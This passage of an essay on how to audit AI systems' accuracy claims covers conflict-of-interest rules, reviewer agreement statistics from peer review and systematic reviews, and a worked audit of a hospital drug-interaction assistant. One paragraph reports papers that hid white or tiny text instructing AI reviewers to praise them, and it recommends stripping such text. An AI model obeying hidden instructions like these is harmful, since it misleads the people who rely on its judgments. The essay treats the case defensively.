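The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appointed the auditor (grade 3), but the auditor used the company's own model (0) and relied on the system's account of itself (0), the audit would get 0. OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT for Clinicians with physicians on HealthBench Professional could get no more than 1, because OpenAI ran the test. Pharmacists who marked a drug assistant's answers without using AI would get 3 on the second question, even if they got only 2 on the first because the company had hired them.

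The second question matters because AI models tend to miss the same things. If two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then the chance that both miss a fault is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two auditors each miss 10% of errors, the chance that both miss a given error is 1% if their misses are unrelated and 10% if they always coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, which raises the chance that both miss the error to about 5%.

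Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal team using the audited system's own model family would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, compared with 77% to 90% for an outside firm with different AI tools and securely sealed records. These figures are based on assumptions rather than measurements, including that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside firm paid by the audited company 90%, and an auditor appointed by a third party all of them.

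The Gujarat results suggest that 90% is far too high when the audited company also chooses the auditor. The auditors there worked for outside firms that the plants paid, yet they reported at most 12% of the plants that broke the particulate limit (7/59). Some auditors may not have measured properly, so the 12% and the 90% aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference between grades 2 and 3 on the first question may matter much more than one point implies.

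The grades also don't measure whether the auditors are competent or the test is good. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that a badly designed audit with a high grade provides only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Whether enough competent people would remain

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude most of the people who know enough to audit AI systems. This is a serious problem for evaluation specialists, because much of the experience of testing the newest models is inside the companies that make them and a few organisations that work closely with those companies. The problem may also be unavoidable in tiny fields, such as the study of Palmyrene inscriptions, where all the qualified people may know each other.

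Ties to AI companies are a much smaller problem among pharmacists, physicians and lawyers, most of whom have never worked for one. Even so, the rules have to specify which ties count. Ahmed Sayed and colleagues (2024) found that 57% of eligible American physicians received at least one payment from makers of drugs or medical devices between 2013 and 2022, though most received small amounts. If an audit of a drug assistant excluded everyone who had ever accepted such a payment, it would lose more than half of its physician candidates and do little to prevent bias towards the assistant's maker.

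The best answer to the objection is that the Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems became more truthful once they were appointed, paid and checked differently. Auditors of AI systems can likewise include people who once took a fee from a developer, as long as the developer doesn't choose them, pay them or control their next job. But people who own shares in the developer or have a pending job application there should not mark its system's answers, because changing how auditors are paid doesn't remove those conflicts.

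Experts with weaker ties to the company can still contribute without the final say, as on some medical guideline panels. They can suggest questions, explain how a system works and point out mistakes in the answer key. Auditors can also test whether ties affect experts' marks by mixing in answers from rival companies and hiding which company produced each answer. For example, experts with ties to the company might accept 92% of its answers and 85% of its rivals', while experts without ties accept 86% and 84%. The gap is 7 points for experts with ties and 2 points for those without, so the ties appear to account for 5 points. But if each percentage came from a separate set of 200 answers, the margin of error on that difference would be about 9 points. A small audit therefore can't show that a tie is harmless, and its final score should exclude marks from experts with ties to the company.

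## Lessons from peer review and systematic reviews

Auditors with no ties to an AI company can still miss errors and contradict one another. Researchers have measured how often experts do both in peer review and systematic reviews. In peer review, journals and conferences ask specialists to judge manuscripts, usually with brief instructions. In a systematic review, a team gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and assesses them under rules written in advance.

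### How often peer reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journal reviewers, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17, and the average intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was 0.34, so about two-thirds of the variation in ratings came from the reviewers rather than the manuscripts. By the formula for averaging raters, the mean of three reviewers' ratings would have an ICC of about 0.61, and a journal would need about 18 reviewers per manuscript to reach 0.9. An audit that asked two or three experts for their overall opinion of each answer could be similarly unreliable.

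Studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement among reviewers, which suggests that small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that studies reporting high agreement are less credible. Readers should be just as wary when a company reports excellent agreement between its experts on a few dozen answers.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (2013) argues that peer review's poor reputation is partly due to the use of Cohen's kappa. Using a different version of the statistic, it found that reviewers at a German medical journal agreed substantially about which manuscripts to accept, but not about which to reject. This finding offers auditors little reassurance, because their main job is to find answers that should be rejected.

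### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, looked back at it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second, larger experiment, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

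| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (including papers withdrawn in 2021) | 101 | 580 |
| **Split decisions** | **26%** | **23%** |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 38% | 35% |
| **Acceptances that the other committee rejected** | **49%** | **51%** |

The two committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but when one accepted a paper, the other had only an even chance of accepting it too. On 24 papers in 2021, the members of each committee agreed with one another, but the two committees reached opposite decisions. A unanimous verdict from three pharmacists is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because three others might unanimously reach the opposite one.

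Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 split papers. Respondents considered the paper borderline in 48% of the replies, stood by the original decision in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. Some splits arose because one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Evidence can settle such disagreements, so auditors should have to record their reason for each rejection and show it to colleagues who passed the answer.

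Committees disagreed most about rare categories. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 papers for the conference's two highest honours and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers could also flag papers for an ethics check. One set of committees flagged 23 and the other 22, again with only three in common. "Severe" errors are also rare, so an auditor who counts them should expect a second auditor to produce a rather different list.

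The overlap between two auditors' lists of errors can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one pharmacist finds 20 wrong answers, another finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second pharmacist caught 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second also caught 60% of all the wrong answers, the total is 18 / 0.6, or 30. Together they found 26, so they probably missed about four. The same calculation for the NeurIPS ethics flags gives about 169 papers, of which the committees together flagged 42. That estimate is very rough, because only three papers were flagged by both committees and some flags may have been unnecessary. The method assumes that the two people work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice both tend to miss the hard errors, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate.

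### Opinion and correctness

To find out why the 2014 committees disagreed, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score for a paper into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers recognise + the reviewer's general strictness + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variance was 1.28 for shared judgment, 0.24 for strictness and 1.27 for personal opinion, so strictness accounted for only about 9% of the variation and the other two for about 46% each. HealthBench's physicians, who marked specific criteria, also differed little in general strictness. The conference corrected for harsh and lenient reviewers, but this cannot remove the effect of personal opinion.

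Some of those opinions concern matters such as novelty, which may have no right answer. An accuracy audit can avoid much of this problem by asking whether a dose is correct rather than whether the answer is "good". The NeurIPS figures are probably too pessimistic for an audit that asks narrow questions and about right for one that uses broad scales, as the three psychiatrists did.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the reviewers' scores had predicted how often other researchers would cite the papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more. They conclude that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at picking out the best. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the accepted papers had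 similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. But unlike most agreement studies, this one compares experts' verdicts with a later outcome.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Researchers can measure how many mistakes reviewers miss by planting some. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each paper. On the first paper, before any training, the reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

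If every reviewer independently had the same 29% chance of catching each major error, three reviewers would together catch 64% of them (1 − 0.713³), and it would take nine to catch 95%. In practice it would take more, because some errors were much harder to notice than others. Reviewers were best at spotting a biased method of assigning patients to treatments and were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

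Reviewers who recommended rejection found more of the errors. More than 60% of them reported the biased assignment, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject. A reviewer who finds one good reason to reject a paper may not list the others, so the counts could understate what reviewers noticed. Auditors should therefore ask raters to list every error or to mark each criterion separately.

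The *BMJ* reviewers were also taking part in a trial of training, reported earlier in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). Some attended a workshop, some received a package to study at home and the rest got neither. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors in the next paper, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection.

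In Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers found 2.7. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis, found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although results varied a good deal between trials. Adding a statistical reviewer did improve the final manuscripts, which is a reason to include a statistician in an audit.

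Seniority doesn't help much either. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) analyzed editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers for a specialty journal. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict better reviews. Reviewers who had finished their training within the previous ten years did slightly better than those who had finished earlier. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* (2023), however, cites evidence that a background in statistics or epidemiology predicts higher ratings. Both findings rest on editors' opinions of the reviews, which may not reflect how many errors the reviewers caught.

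A certificate from a one-day course is therefore poor evidence that someone can mark AI answers. It is better to plant errors in the answers, publish the share each rater catches, and repeat the test during a long audit. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a pharmacist who notices a dose that is a hundred times too high may still overlook a plausible dose that suits only patients with healthy kidneys.

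### Suggested reviewers and famous names

Many journals let authors suggest reviewers. In 2006 Sara Schroter and colleagues compared 788 reviews of 329 manuscripts at ten biomedical journals. Author-suggested reviewers wrote reports as good as those by reviewers chosen by editors, but recommended acceptance more often. An AI company that proposes its own auditors may likewise get careful reports with generous verdicts. Letting authors suggest reviewers also creates an opportunity for fraud. In 2015 the publisher BioMed Central retracted 43 papers because of fabricated reviews, many of them sent from invented email addresses that had been suggested to the journals.

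A well-known author's name can also affect a reviewer's verdict. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) asked hundreds of researchers to review the same finance paper, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only his colleague's. An auditor who knows that an answer comes from a famous laboratory's newest model could easily be swayed as much.

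Hiding authors' names doesn't necessarily make reviewers agree more. Bornmann and colleagues tested whether blinding explained why agreement differed between studies and did not find it to be a significant factor. A famous name can raise agreement by pushing every reviewer in the same direction. Auditors should hide which system wrote each answer, even if their agreement, as measured by kappa, falls.

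### Reviews written by AI

Some reviewers now have an AI model write their reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells a detector of AI-written text, estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The company profits from concern about such text, and, as the Workado case shows, detectors can be far less accurate than advertised. But *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), a study of the same conference by Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues, also found widespread use. It estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of that year's reviews. Borderline papers that received an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers that didn't.

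In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions, in white or tiny text, for AI models to review them favourably. Auditors who use AI graders should strip hidden text from answers and sources before grading.

A rater who secretly pastes answers into a chatbot is a bigger problem for an audit than for a conference, because the chatbot may be the product being audited or may share its mistakes. The audit would then report a model's opinion as a physician's. AI detectors are too unreliable to rule this out. Auditors can state in the contract which uses of AI are allowed, and can plant errors that leading models are known to miss. They should contact any rater who misses only those errors, since that rater may have relied on a chatbot.

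### How a systematic review works

Systematic reviewers have much less freedom than peer reviewers, who mostly decide for themselves what to look for. The Cochrane review of reviewer training is an example of how systematic reviewers work.

A systematic review team first writes a protocol, which sets out the question, the outcomes to measure and the planned analysis, and puts it in a public register. The team can still change the plan later, but readers can see what changed.

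The protocol includes rules for which studies count. Cochrane's reviewers accepted only randomised trials that compared training with no training, usual practice or some other measure. Without this rule, they could have kept an unrandomised study that showed a large benefit and dropped one that didn't. They searched for trials up to 27 April 2022 and found ten.

An audit needs similar rules for removing questions. Suppose a drug assistant gets 184 of 200 questions right, or 92%. The auditors then remove ten questions they consider ambiguous, eight of which the assistant got wrong. Its score is now 182 of 190, or 96%, which meets the company's claim of 95%. The ten questions may have been ambiguous, but auditors who look for ambiguity only among the wrong answers will nearly always raise the score. They should screen every question before the test, or have someone who hasn't seen the answers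 decide which to remove.

Next, two people independently read each study's summary and decide whether it qualifies. In a 2020 experiment by Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues, a single reader wrongly excluded 13% of the relevant studies, while two readers together missed 3%. If the two readers' mistakes had been unrelated, they would have missed under 2% (0.13²). Even so, adding a second reader removed most of the errors, which strongly supports having two people mark each answer in an audit.

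The reviewers also fill in a form on possible bias in each study. Finally, they grade the certainty of each conclusion as high, moderate, low or very low, commonly using a system called GRADE. They lower the grade for reasons such as badly run studies, small samples or contradictory results. Cochrane had moderate certainty that emailing peer reviewers a reminder about checklists makes little or no difference, low certainty that training helps them find errors, and very low certainty about a video course's effect on agreement.

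Auditors could grade their conclusions in the same way. A score of "93%, give or take 4 points" looks equally trustworthy whether the questions came from hospital wards or the company's marketing department. Auditors might rate the score for common drugs as high certainty and the one for children's medicines as low certainty, because the latter relied on few questions and a disputed answer key.

### Experienced raters with the same form

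Cochrane's current form for randomised trials is called RoB 2, for "risk of bias". It covers five areas: how the researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether patients received the intended treatment, missing data, how the researchers measured the outcome, and whether they reported results selectively. In each area, raters answer questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A set procedure turns these answers into a rating for that area of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is usually the worst of the five.

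The earlier version had produced poor agreement. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014) compared the ratings in published Cochrane reviews with those of two outsiders, who rated 109 physical therapy trials and resolved their disagreements. The kappa for the overall rating was 0.02, hardly better than chance. Each team had reached its own consensus, so, as at NeurIPS, agreement within a team did not show whether another team would agree.

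*RoB 2* (2019), which introduced the new version, acknowledged that raters had found parts of the old one confusing. But the new version's more detailed questions did not solve the problem. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four experienced raters apply the new form to 70 trials. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.45 on how the researchers had assigned patients, 0.04 on one version of the questions about whether patients got the intended treatment, and 0.16 overall. Overall agreement was probably low partly because the worst area decides the overall rating, so a disagreement in any one area can change the final result. A rule that fails a whole AI answer for one false statement has the same effect.

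The raters had trouble with the form's new terminology, the wording of its questions, and their own poor knowledge of the trials' topics. Someone who knows how to assess a trial in general may not know which missing data matter in a study of back pain. A written rubric therefore doesn't remove the need for domain experts.

These raters had read the official guidance but had not practised together. *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether preparation would help. Four raters assessed trials of cannabis for people with multiple sclerosis. On the first five trials their overall kappa was −0.15, worse than chance. They then wrote instructions on how to answer each question for this treatment and disease. With the instructions, kappa rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and was 0.42 on the other eleven.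 The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

The practice and writing took about 40 hours. At roughly two hours saved per trial, the team would recover that time after about 19 trials, and an audit with hundreds of answers would probably recover it quickly. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier trials, and a kappa of 0.42 is still modest. But *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration’s tool for assessing the risk of bias* (2014) also cites a study of the older form in which review-specific instructions were associated with better agreement.

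General training seems less reliable. In *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* (2019), 19 trained assessors used a structured manual to judge the quality of medical experts' reports on people's ability to work, a task close to an AI auditor's. After the training, none reported difficulty understanding the manual, but on average they agreed on the main verdict only 47% of the time. Auditors can't rely on raters to say when a rubric is unclear. They need to have all the raters mark the same 20 or 30 trial answers, compare the marks, and write down how to handle each kind of case the raters disagreed on.

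They also need to check that raters follow the instructions. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* describes an examination of 208 published reviews whose reviewers said they had used RoB 2. For 34% of the reviews, it was unclear whether the reviewers had followed the guidance, in some cases because they had used the old form instead.

### Conflict rules for reviews and guidelines

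The organisations that produce systematic reviews and treatment guidelines have had to decide how many people with conflicts of interest to allow. Under the policy that Cochrane introduced in 2020, at least two-thirds of a review's authors must have no relevant financial conflict, and neither the first nor the last author may have one. Companies with a financial interest in the result can't fund the review, and their employees can't write it. Authors who ran one of the trials under review may not assess that trial. Similarly, an audit could bar anyone who wrote a question or its reference answer from ruling on complaints about it.

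Guideline panels have a harder task, because they also decide what doctors should do. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) set standards for them in the United States:

- Candidates declare their financial, intellectual and institutional interests in writing before the organisers choose the panel.
- Members sell investments that the guideline could affect and leave companies' advisory boards.
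- Members with conflicts are at most a minority, and the chair has none.
- Funders play no part in developing the guideline.

OpenAI's role in HealthBench would break the last of these rules. The Institute of Medicine accepts that the people who know a subject best often have conflicts of interest, and suggests that they advise the panel or comment on drafts without being members. The main American heart associations have been more lenient, allowing half of a panel to have ties to industry but excluding those members from votes on the relevant recommendations.

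Disclosure alone is a weak safeguard, partly because people don't see their own bias. In a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 7% of guideline authors thought their ties to companies had affected their own recommendations, while nearly 20% thought their co-authors' recommendations were subject to industry influence.

A panel can also be biased without any company's money, because specialists tend to favour the procedures they perform. In one study of six operations, primary care providers judged surgery inappropriate in 10% to 42% of the cases that surgeons who did the operation had judged appropriate. Surgeons might therefore rate an AI system that recommends an operation more highly than family doctors would. The 2011 standards call for panels with several kinds of clinician, experts in method, and patients.

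The drug assistant shows why patients belong there. Apixaban prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but makes bleeding more likely. The Institute of Medicine cites a study in which patients at risk put more weight on avoiding a stroke, and less on avoiding a bleed, than physicians did. If physicians alone set the penalty for each kind of wrong answer, they might penalise the assistant too heavily for understating the risk of bleeding and too lightly for scaring patients off the drug. Patients may struggle with technical discussions, as the institute acknowledges, so they may be more useful in setting the penalties than in marking the answers.

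The standards also require panels to explain differences of opinion, publish a draft for comment and record in writing why they did or didn't accept each outside reviewer's suggestion. An audit report would benefit from all three.

### Who must validate an AI tool

Systematic reviewers increasingly use AI to find studies, extract data and assess bias, so they must decide whether they can trust it. A group of researchers wrote guidance called Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). Cochrane and three similar organisations endorsed its aims in a joint statement (Flemyng et al., 2025).

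The statement divides responsibility among three groups. Developers must assess their own tools and publish the results, including where the test data came from and what the tool does badly. Reviewers should also consider evaluations by independent specialists with no stake in the tool's performance, "whenever available". Reviewers remain responsible for everything in their review, and may need to test the tool on their own topic before relying on it.

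Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, distinguish validation from verification. *Validation* tests whether a tool performs well enough on a kind of task, for example by comparing the studies it selects with those selected by people. *Verification* checks the particular output that someone plans to use. A company's claim of 95% accuracy calls for validation. A doctor who looks up a dose suggested by an AI assistant before prescribing it is doing verification, which is still necessary even if the assistant did well in an audit.

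Independent tests are scarce, so it is understandable to let reviewers rely on a developer's tests when there are no others, but that rule is too weak for an advertised accuracy figure. A review team can add its own check, though it will often be small. If a tool finds all 50 studies that the team already knows to be relevant, the team can conclude from the rule of three only that the tool probably misses fewer than 6% of relevant studies. Thomas and Hair say that the field has not agreed on how good a tool must be. Thomas also leads the development of EPPI-Reviewer, software for systematic reviews, as Thomas disclosed in slides for the EBM-Netzwerk, a German-language network for evidence-based medicine. Developers' knowledge is useful in writing such guidance, but people who sell or build tools shouldn't set the pass mark.

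Validation also requires a trustworthy standard of comparison. *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o agreed little with Cochrane authors' ratings on the risk-of-bias tool RoB 2. The model is now old, but the result would be hard to interpret for any model, because the study cites kappas between human raters ranging from 0.19 to 0.63 across reviews. When human raters agree so little, low agreement between the AI and the Cochrane authors may reflect mistakes by either.

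The American standards for systematic reviews also date from 2011. The National Academies started the *Finding What Works in Health Care* project to update them, including to address the use and human oversight of AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A manuscript stays the same while reviewers judge it, and anyone who doubted the NeurIPS results could read the same papers today. Auditors can measure agreement just as well by having everyone mark the same recorded answers, but the error rate they find applies only to the version of the AI system they tested.

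Systematic reviews are also too slow for auditing AI systems. Cochrane published its review of reviewer training 19 months after searching for studies. The delay did little harm because peer reviewers change slowly, but a company might replace its model several times in 19 months. From one version to the next, auditors can keep the protocol, the trained raters and the instructions for difficult cases. They still have to collect new answers. If each version gets different questions, they would need about 1,050 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92%. Giving both versions the same questions would usually take fewer, but the company could have trained the newer version on them.

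An editor decides whether to publish one paper and can reject it for a single fatal flaw, whereas an auditor estimates how often a system is wrong. Some disagreements between reviewers therefore do less harm in an audit. In 2021 the two sets of NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of the papers but accepted almost the same share overall, 23.4% and 22.1%. Two panels of pharmacists could likewise disagree about many individual answers and still report similar error rates, as long as they were equally strict.

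Auditors can't count on different panels being equally strict. At NeurIPS, senior committee members adjusted decisions to keep standards consistent, and conference organizers know roughly how many papers they want. Pharmacists checking AI answers should have no such target. If one panel is stricter than another, marking more answers won't make their error rates converge, and two panels with similar rates may both be too lenient. An audit that reports an error rate therefore depends more than a journal does on seeded errors and practice marking, which can show how strict the raters are before they start.

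## Putting a panel together

Suppose a group of hospitals is thinking of buying the drug assistant and wants to check the company's claim that it answers drug-interaction questions correctly 95% of the time. The hospitals pay for the audit, so the company has no say in who carries it out. They appoint a chair, who appoints the rest of the panel.

### Fixing the claim and drawing the questions

The chair first asks the company what the claim covers. If it covers only adults taking two drugs, the panel tests only those cases and states the limit next to the result. If the company doesn't reply, the chair assumes, as a buyer would, that the claim covers any drug interaction question that comes up on a ward.

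Two senior pharmacists, who will not mark any answers, write the marking rules. A correct answer must state whether the drugs interact, give a severity rating that matches at least one of three named databases as it stood on a fixed date, and recommend something a careful hospital pharmacist could accept. Accepting a match with any of the three is lenient, but a stricter rule would penalise the assistant for disagreements between the databases.

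The statistician decides how many questions to ask and draws them at random from the hospitals' records of past enquiries. With 2,400 questions and an error rate near 5%, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. With 500 questions it would be 1.9 points, too wide to distinguish 95% accuracy from 93.5%. The statistician and the chair also set the rule for the verdict. They will confirm the claim if the whole 95% confidence interval for the error rate lies below 5%, reject it if the whole interval lies above 5%, and otherwise call the result unresolved.

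The evaluation specialist buys an ordinary subscription, sends each question in a new chat over two days, and records the version, the settings and the full reply. Someone has to check that the recorded replies are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because the software might have captured only part of their contents. If the recording software cut off a reply just before a warning about bleeding, the pharmacists would blame the assistant for the omission.

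### Choosing and testing the raters

Ten hospital pharmacists apply for six places as raters. The chair rejects anyone who owns shares in the company or hopes to work there. A pharmacist employed by the publisher of a drug database also has a conflict of interest, because the publisher competes with the assistant and supplies part of the answer key. The hospitals' lawyer checks the chair for conflicts of interest.

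The chair should also avoid hiring six people who trained together and use the same reference works. By the calculation for grouped questions, six pharmacists whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about 1.7 independent opinions, and adding more pharmacists with the same correlation would never raise that above two.

The evaluation specialist then gives each candidate 60 answers, 20 of which the senior pharmacists know to be wrong. Suppose one candidate catches 16 of the 20. The 95% interval for the candidate's true catch rate, by a method that suits small samples (Wilson's), is

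(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *p* is 0.8, *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96. This gives a range of about 58% to 92%. The test can therefore rule out a candidate who catches only eight errors, whose true rate is probably between 22% and 61%, but it can't show that someone who catches 16 is better than someone who catches 13. It is also much too small for weighting the raters by their results, as in Cooke's model.

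The chair picks the six highest scorers among the candidates who rejected few sound answers. These six were probably luckier than average, so their scores overstate how many errors they will catch in the audit. During the marking, the panel needs to measure again how many errors they catch.

### Marking the answers

The senior pharmacists collect 200 wrong answers that other assistants have given. The evaluation specialist rewrites these in the style of the audited assistant and mixes them with that assistant's 2,400 answers. After a round of practice marking, two randomly chosen raters mark each answer without seeing each other's marks, and record a reason and a source for every rejection. At three minutes per answer, the marking takes each of the six raters about 43 hours.

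Two specialist pharmacists, who don't know which answers are planted, adjudicate every answer that at least one rater rejected. They decide on the evidence, not by counting votes. If they can't agree, the chair reports the result both with the answer counted as accepted and with it counted as rejected.

Suppose each rater catches 60% of the errors. A pair would catch 84% if their misses were unrelated, but raters' misses rarely are. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. The statistician therefore measures the panel's catch rate directly. Here, the panel catches 160 of the 200 planted errors, or 80%.

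### How the raters' quality decides the verdict

Suppose the adjudicators uphold the rejection of 120 of the 2,400 real answers, or 5%. The assistant's true accuracy may not be 95%, because the panel will have missed some errors and may have rejected some sound answers.

The formula for wrong answer keys corrects for both:

w = (F − f) / (d − f)

Here *w* is the assistant's true error rate, and the panel rejects a share *d* of the wrong answers and *f* of the sound ones. The formula follows from the share of all answers that the panel rejects, *F* = *dw* + *f*(1 − *w*). Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With *F* at 5%, the panel's own error rates determine whether the company's claim holds:

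| Wrong answers rejected (*d*) | Sound answers rejected (*f*) | True error rate (*w*) | Is the assistant at least 95% accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5.0% | Only just |
| 80% | 0% | 6.25% | No |
| 80% | 2% | 3.8% | Yes |
| 58% | 2% | 5.4% | No |
| 92% | 2% | 3.3% | Yes |

The last two rows use the ends of the range for a rater who caught 16 of 20 errors. A test that small isn't enough to decide the verdict, even if the panel knows its other figures exactly. If the rater had caught 160 of 200, the range would be 74% to 85%.

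Because nearly all the answers are sound, the estimate depends heavily on the share of sound answers that the panel wrongly rejects. With a catch rate of 80%, the estimate falls below 5% once that share is just over 1%. Measuring such a small share with planted sound answers would be expensive, because even with 1,000 of them, a measured rate of 1% would have a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points.

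Rechecking the 120 rejected answers takes less work. The chair gives them to two new pharmacists, mixed with 120 accepted ones so that nobody knows which are which. If the new pharmacists reject all 120 again, *f* is close to zero. The estimated error rate is 6.25%, with an interval of about 5.1% to 7.4%, and the panel rejects the company's claim. If they reject only 74 of the 120, the other 46 were mistaken rejections, about 2% of the sound answers. The estimate is 3.8%, with an interval of about 2.9% to 4.8%, and the panel confirms the claim.

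These intervals account for the number of questions and planted errors, but not for the possibility that planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. If the panel caught 80% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, 120 correct rejections would imply an error rate of 8.3%. The statistician should show how the verdict would change if the panel caught a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones.

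### Reporting the result

The chair writes the report, gives the company a short time to correct factual mistakes, and signs the verdict. The report should give the raw count of 120 as well as the corrected rate, so readers who doubt the correction can make their own. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing how often an auditor wrongly flags something, wherever anyone has measured it. They also want auditors to declare whether each record is complete, what population it comes from, and what they excluded and why.

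The verdict also needs an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they apply and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. The evaluation specialist could keep 100 questions private and put them to the AI system every month. If the company announces a new model, or the answers change noticeably, the chair marks the verdict as out of date until the panel has tested the new version.

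### Panels for law, history and chemistry

A panel auditing a legal research tool needs the same roles but much more time per answer. If a lawyer takes half an hour to read the opinions cited in each answer, marking 2,400 answers twice would take 2,400 hours. With 400 hours, the panel could mark 400 answers twice, and the margin of error near a 5% error rate would be about 2.1 points. It could reject a claim of 95% accuracy only if it measured accuracy below about 93%.

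The chair could have law librarians check that the cited cases exist, which leaves the lawyers more time to check what the cases decided. Limiting the audit to, say, three states and recruiting lawyers who practise in each would also help, though the panel would then have no verdict on the other 47. The planted errors should include overruled cases and real cases cited for the opposite of what they decided.

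A history assistant takes questions on more periods and languages than any six historians know. If the claim covers ten specialisms, the panel needs 20 historians so that two can mark each answer, and each historian may see only 40 answers. Those would contain too few planted errors to give a meaningful catch rate for each historian. The statistician could estimate one rate for the whole group, but it might hide a pair who miss nearly everything, so a third historian from each specialism should re-mark a sample. An archivist can confirm that the cited documents exist. For contested questions, historians from rival schools have to agree on the acceptable range of answers before marking starts.

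Chemists can settle some disputes by experiment. If two raters disagree about whether a synthesis works, a third chemist can run it and an analytical chemist can identify the product. One attempt may fail because the chemist made a mistake, so the panel should decide beforehand how many attempts are enough. A safety officer decides which procedures are too dangerous to try, and the raters have to judge those on paper. Software can check much of the arithmetic, such as whether an equation balances, before any chemist reads the answer.

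### When users belong on the panel

Patients can show whether people understand an answer about apixaban, but they shouldn't decide whether the pharmacology is correct. The advice to "avoid NSAIDs" is right, but someone who takes ibuprofen for a bad back may not know that ibuprofen is an NSAID. The evaluation specialist can show patients an answer and ask what they would do next. If one patient in ten would misunderstand it, a test with 22 patients has a 90% chance of including at least one who does.

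Which users to recruit depends on who will use the product. In the hospitals' audit, ward nurses and junior doctors should test the wording, because they will ask the questions. If the company sold the assistant to the public, patients should help choose the questions too, since hospital records don't show what people ask at home.

Tenants belong on a panel for a chatbot that gives housing advice. Clients have less to add to an audit of a research tool that only lawyers use, although they can help decide how serious each kind of error is. A panel for a school history assistant needs teachers and pupils, and one for a chemistry assistant needs the technicians who will follow its instructions.

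The panel should report misunderstandings separately from wrong answers. The company claimed only that its answers are correct, but a hospital choosing a product also needs to know whether people understand them.

### What standards and laws require of auditors

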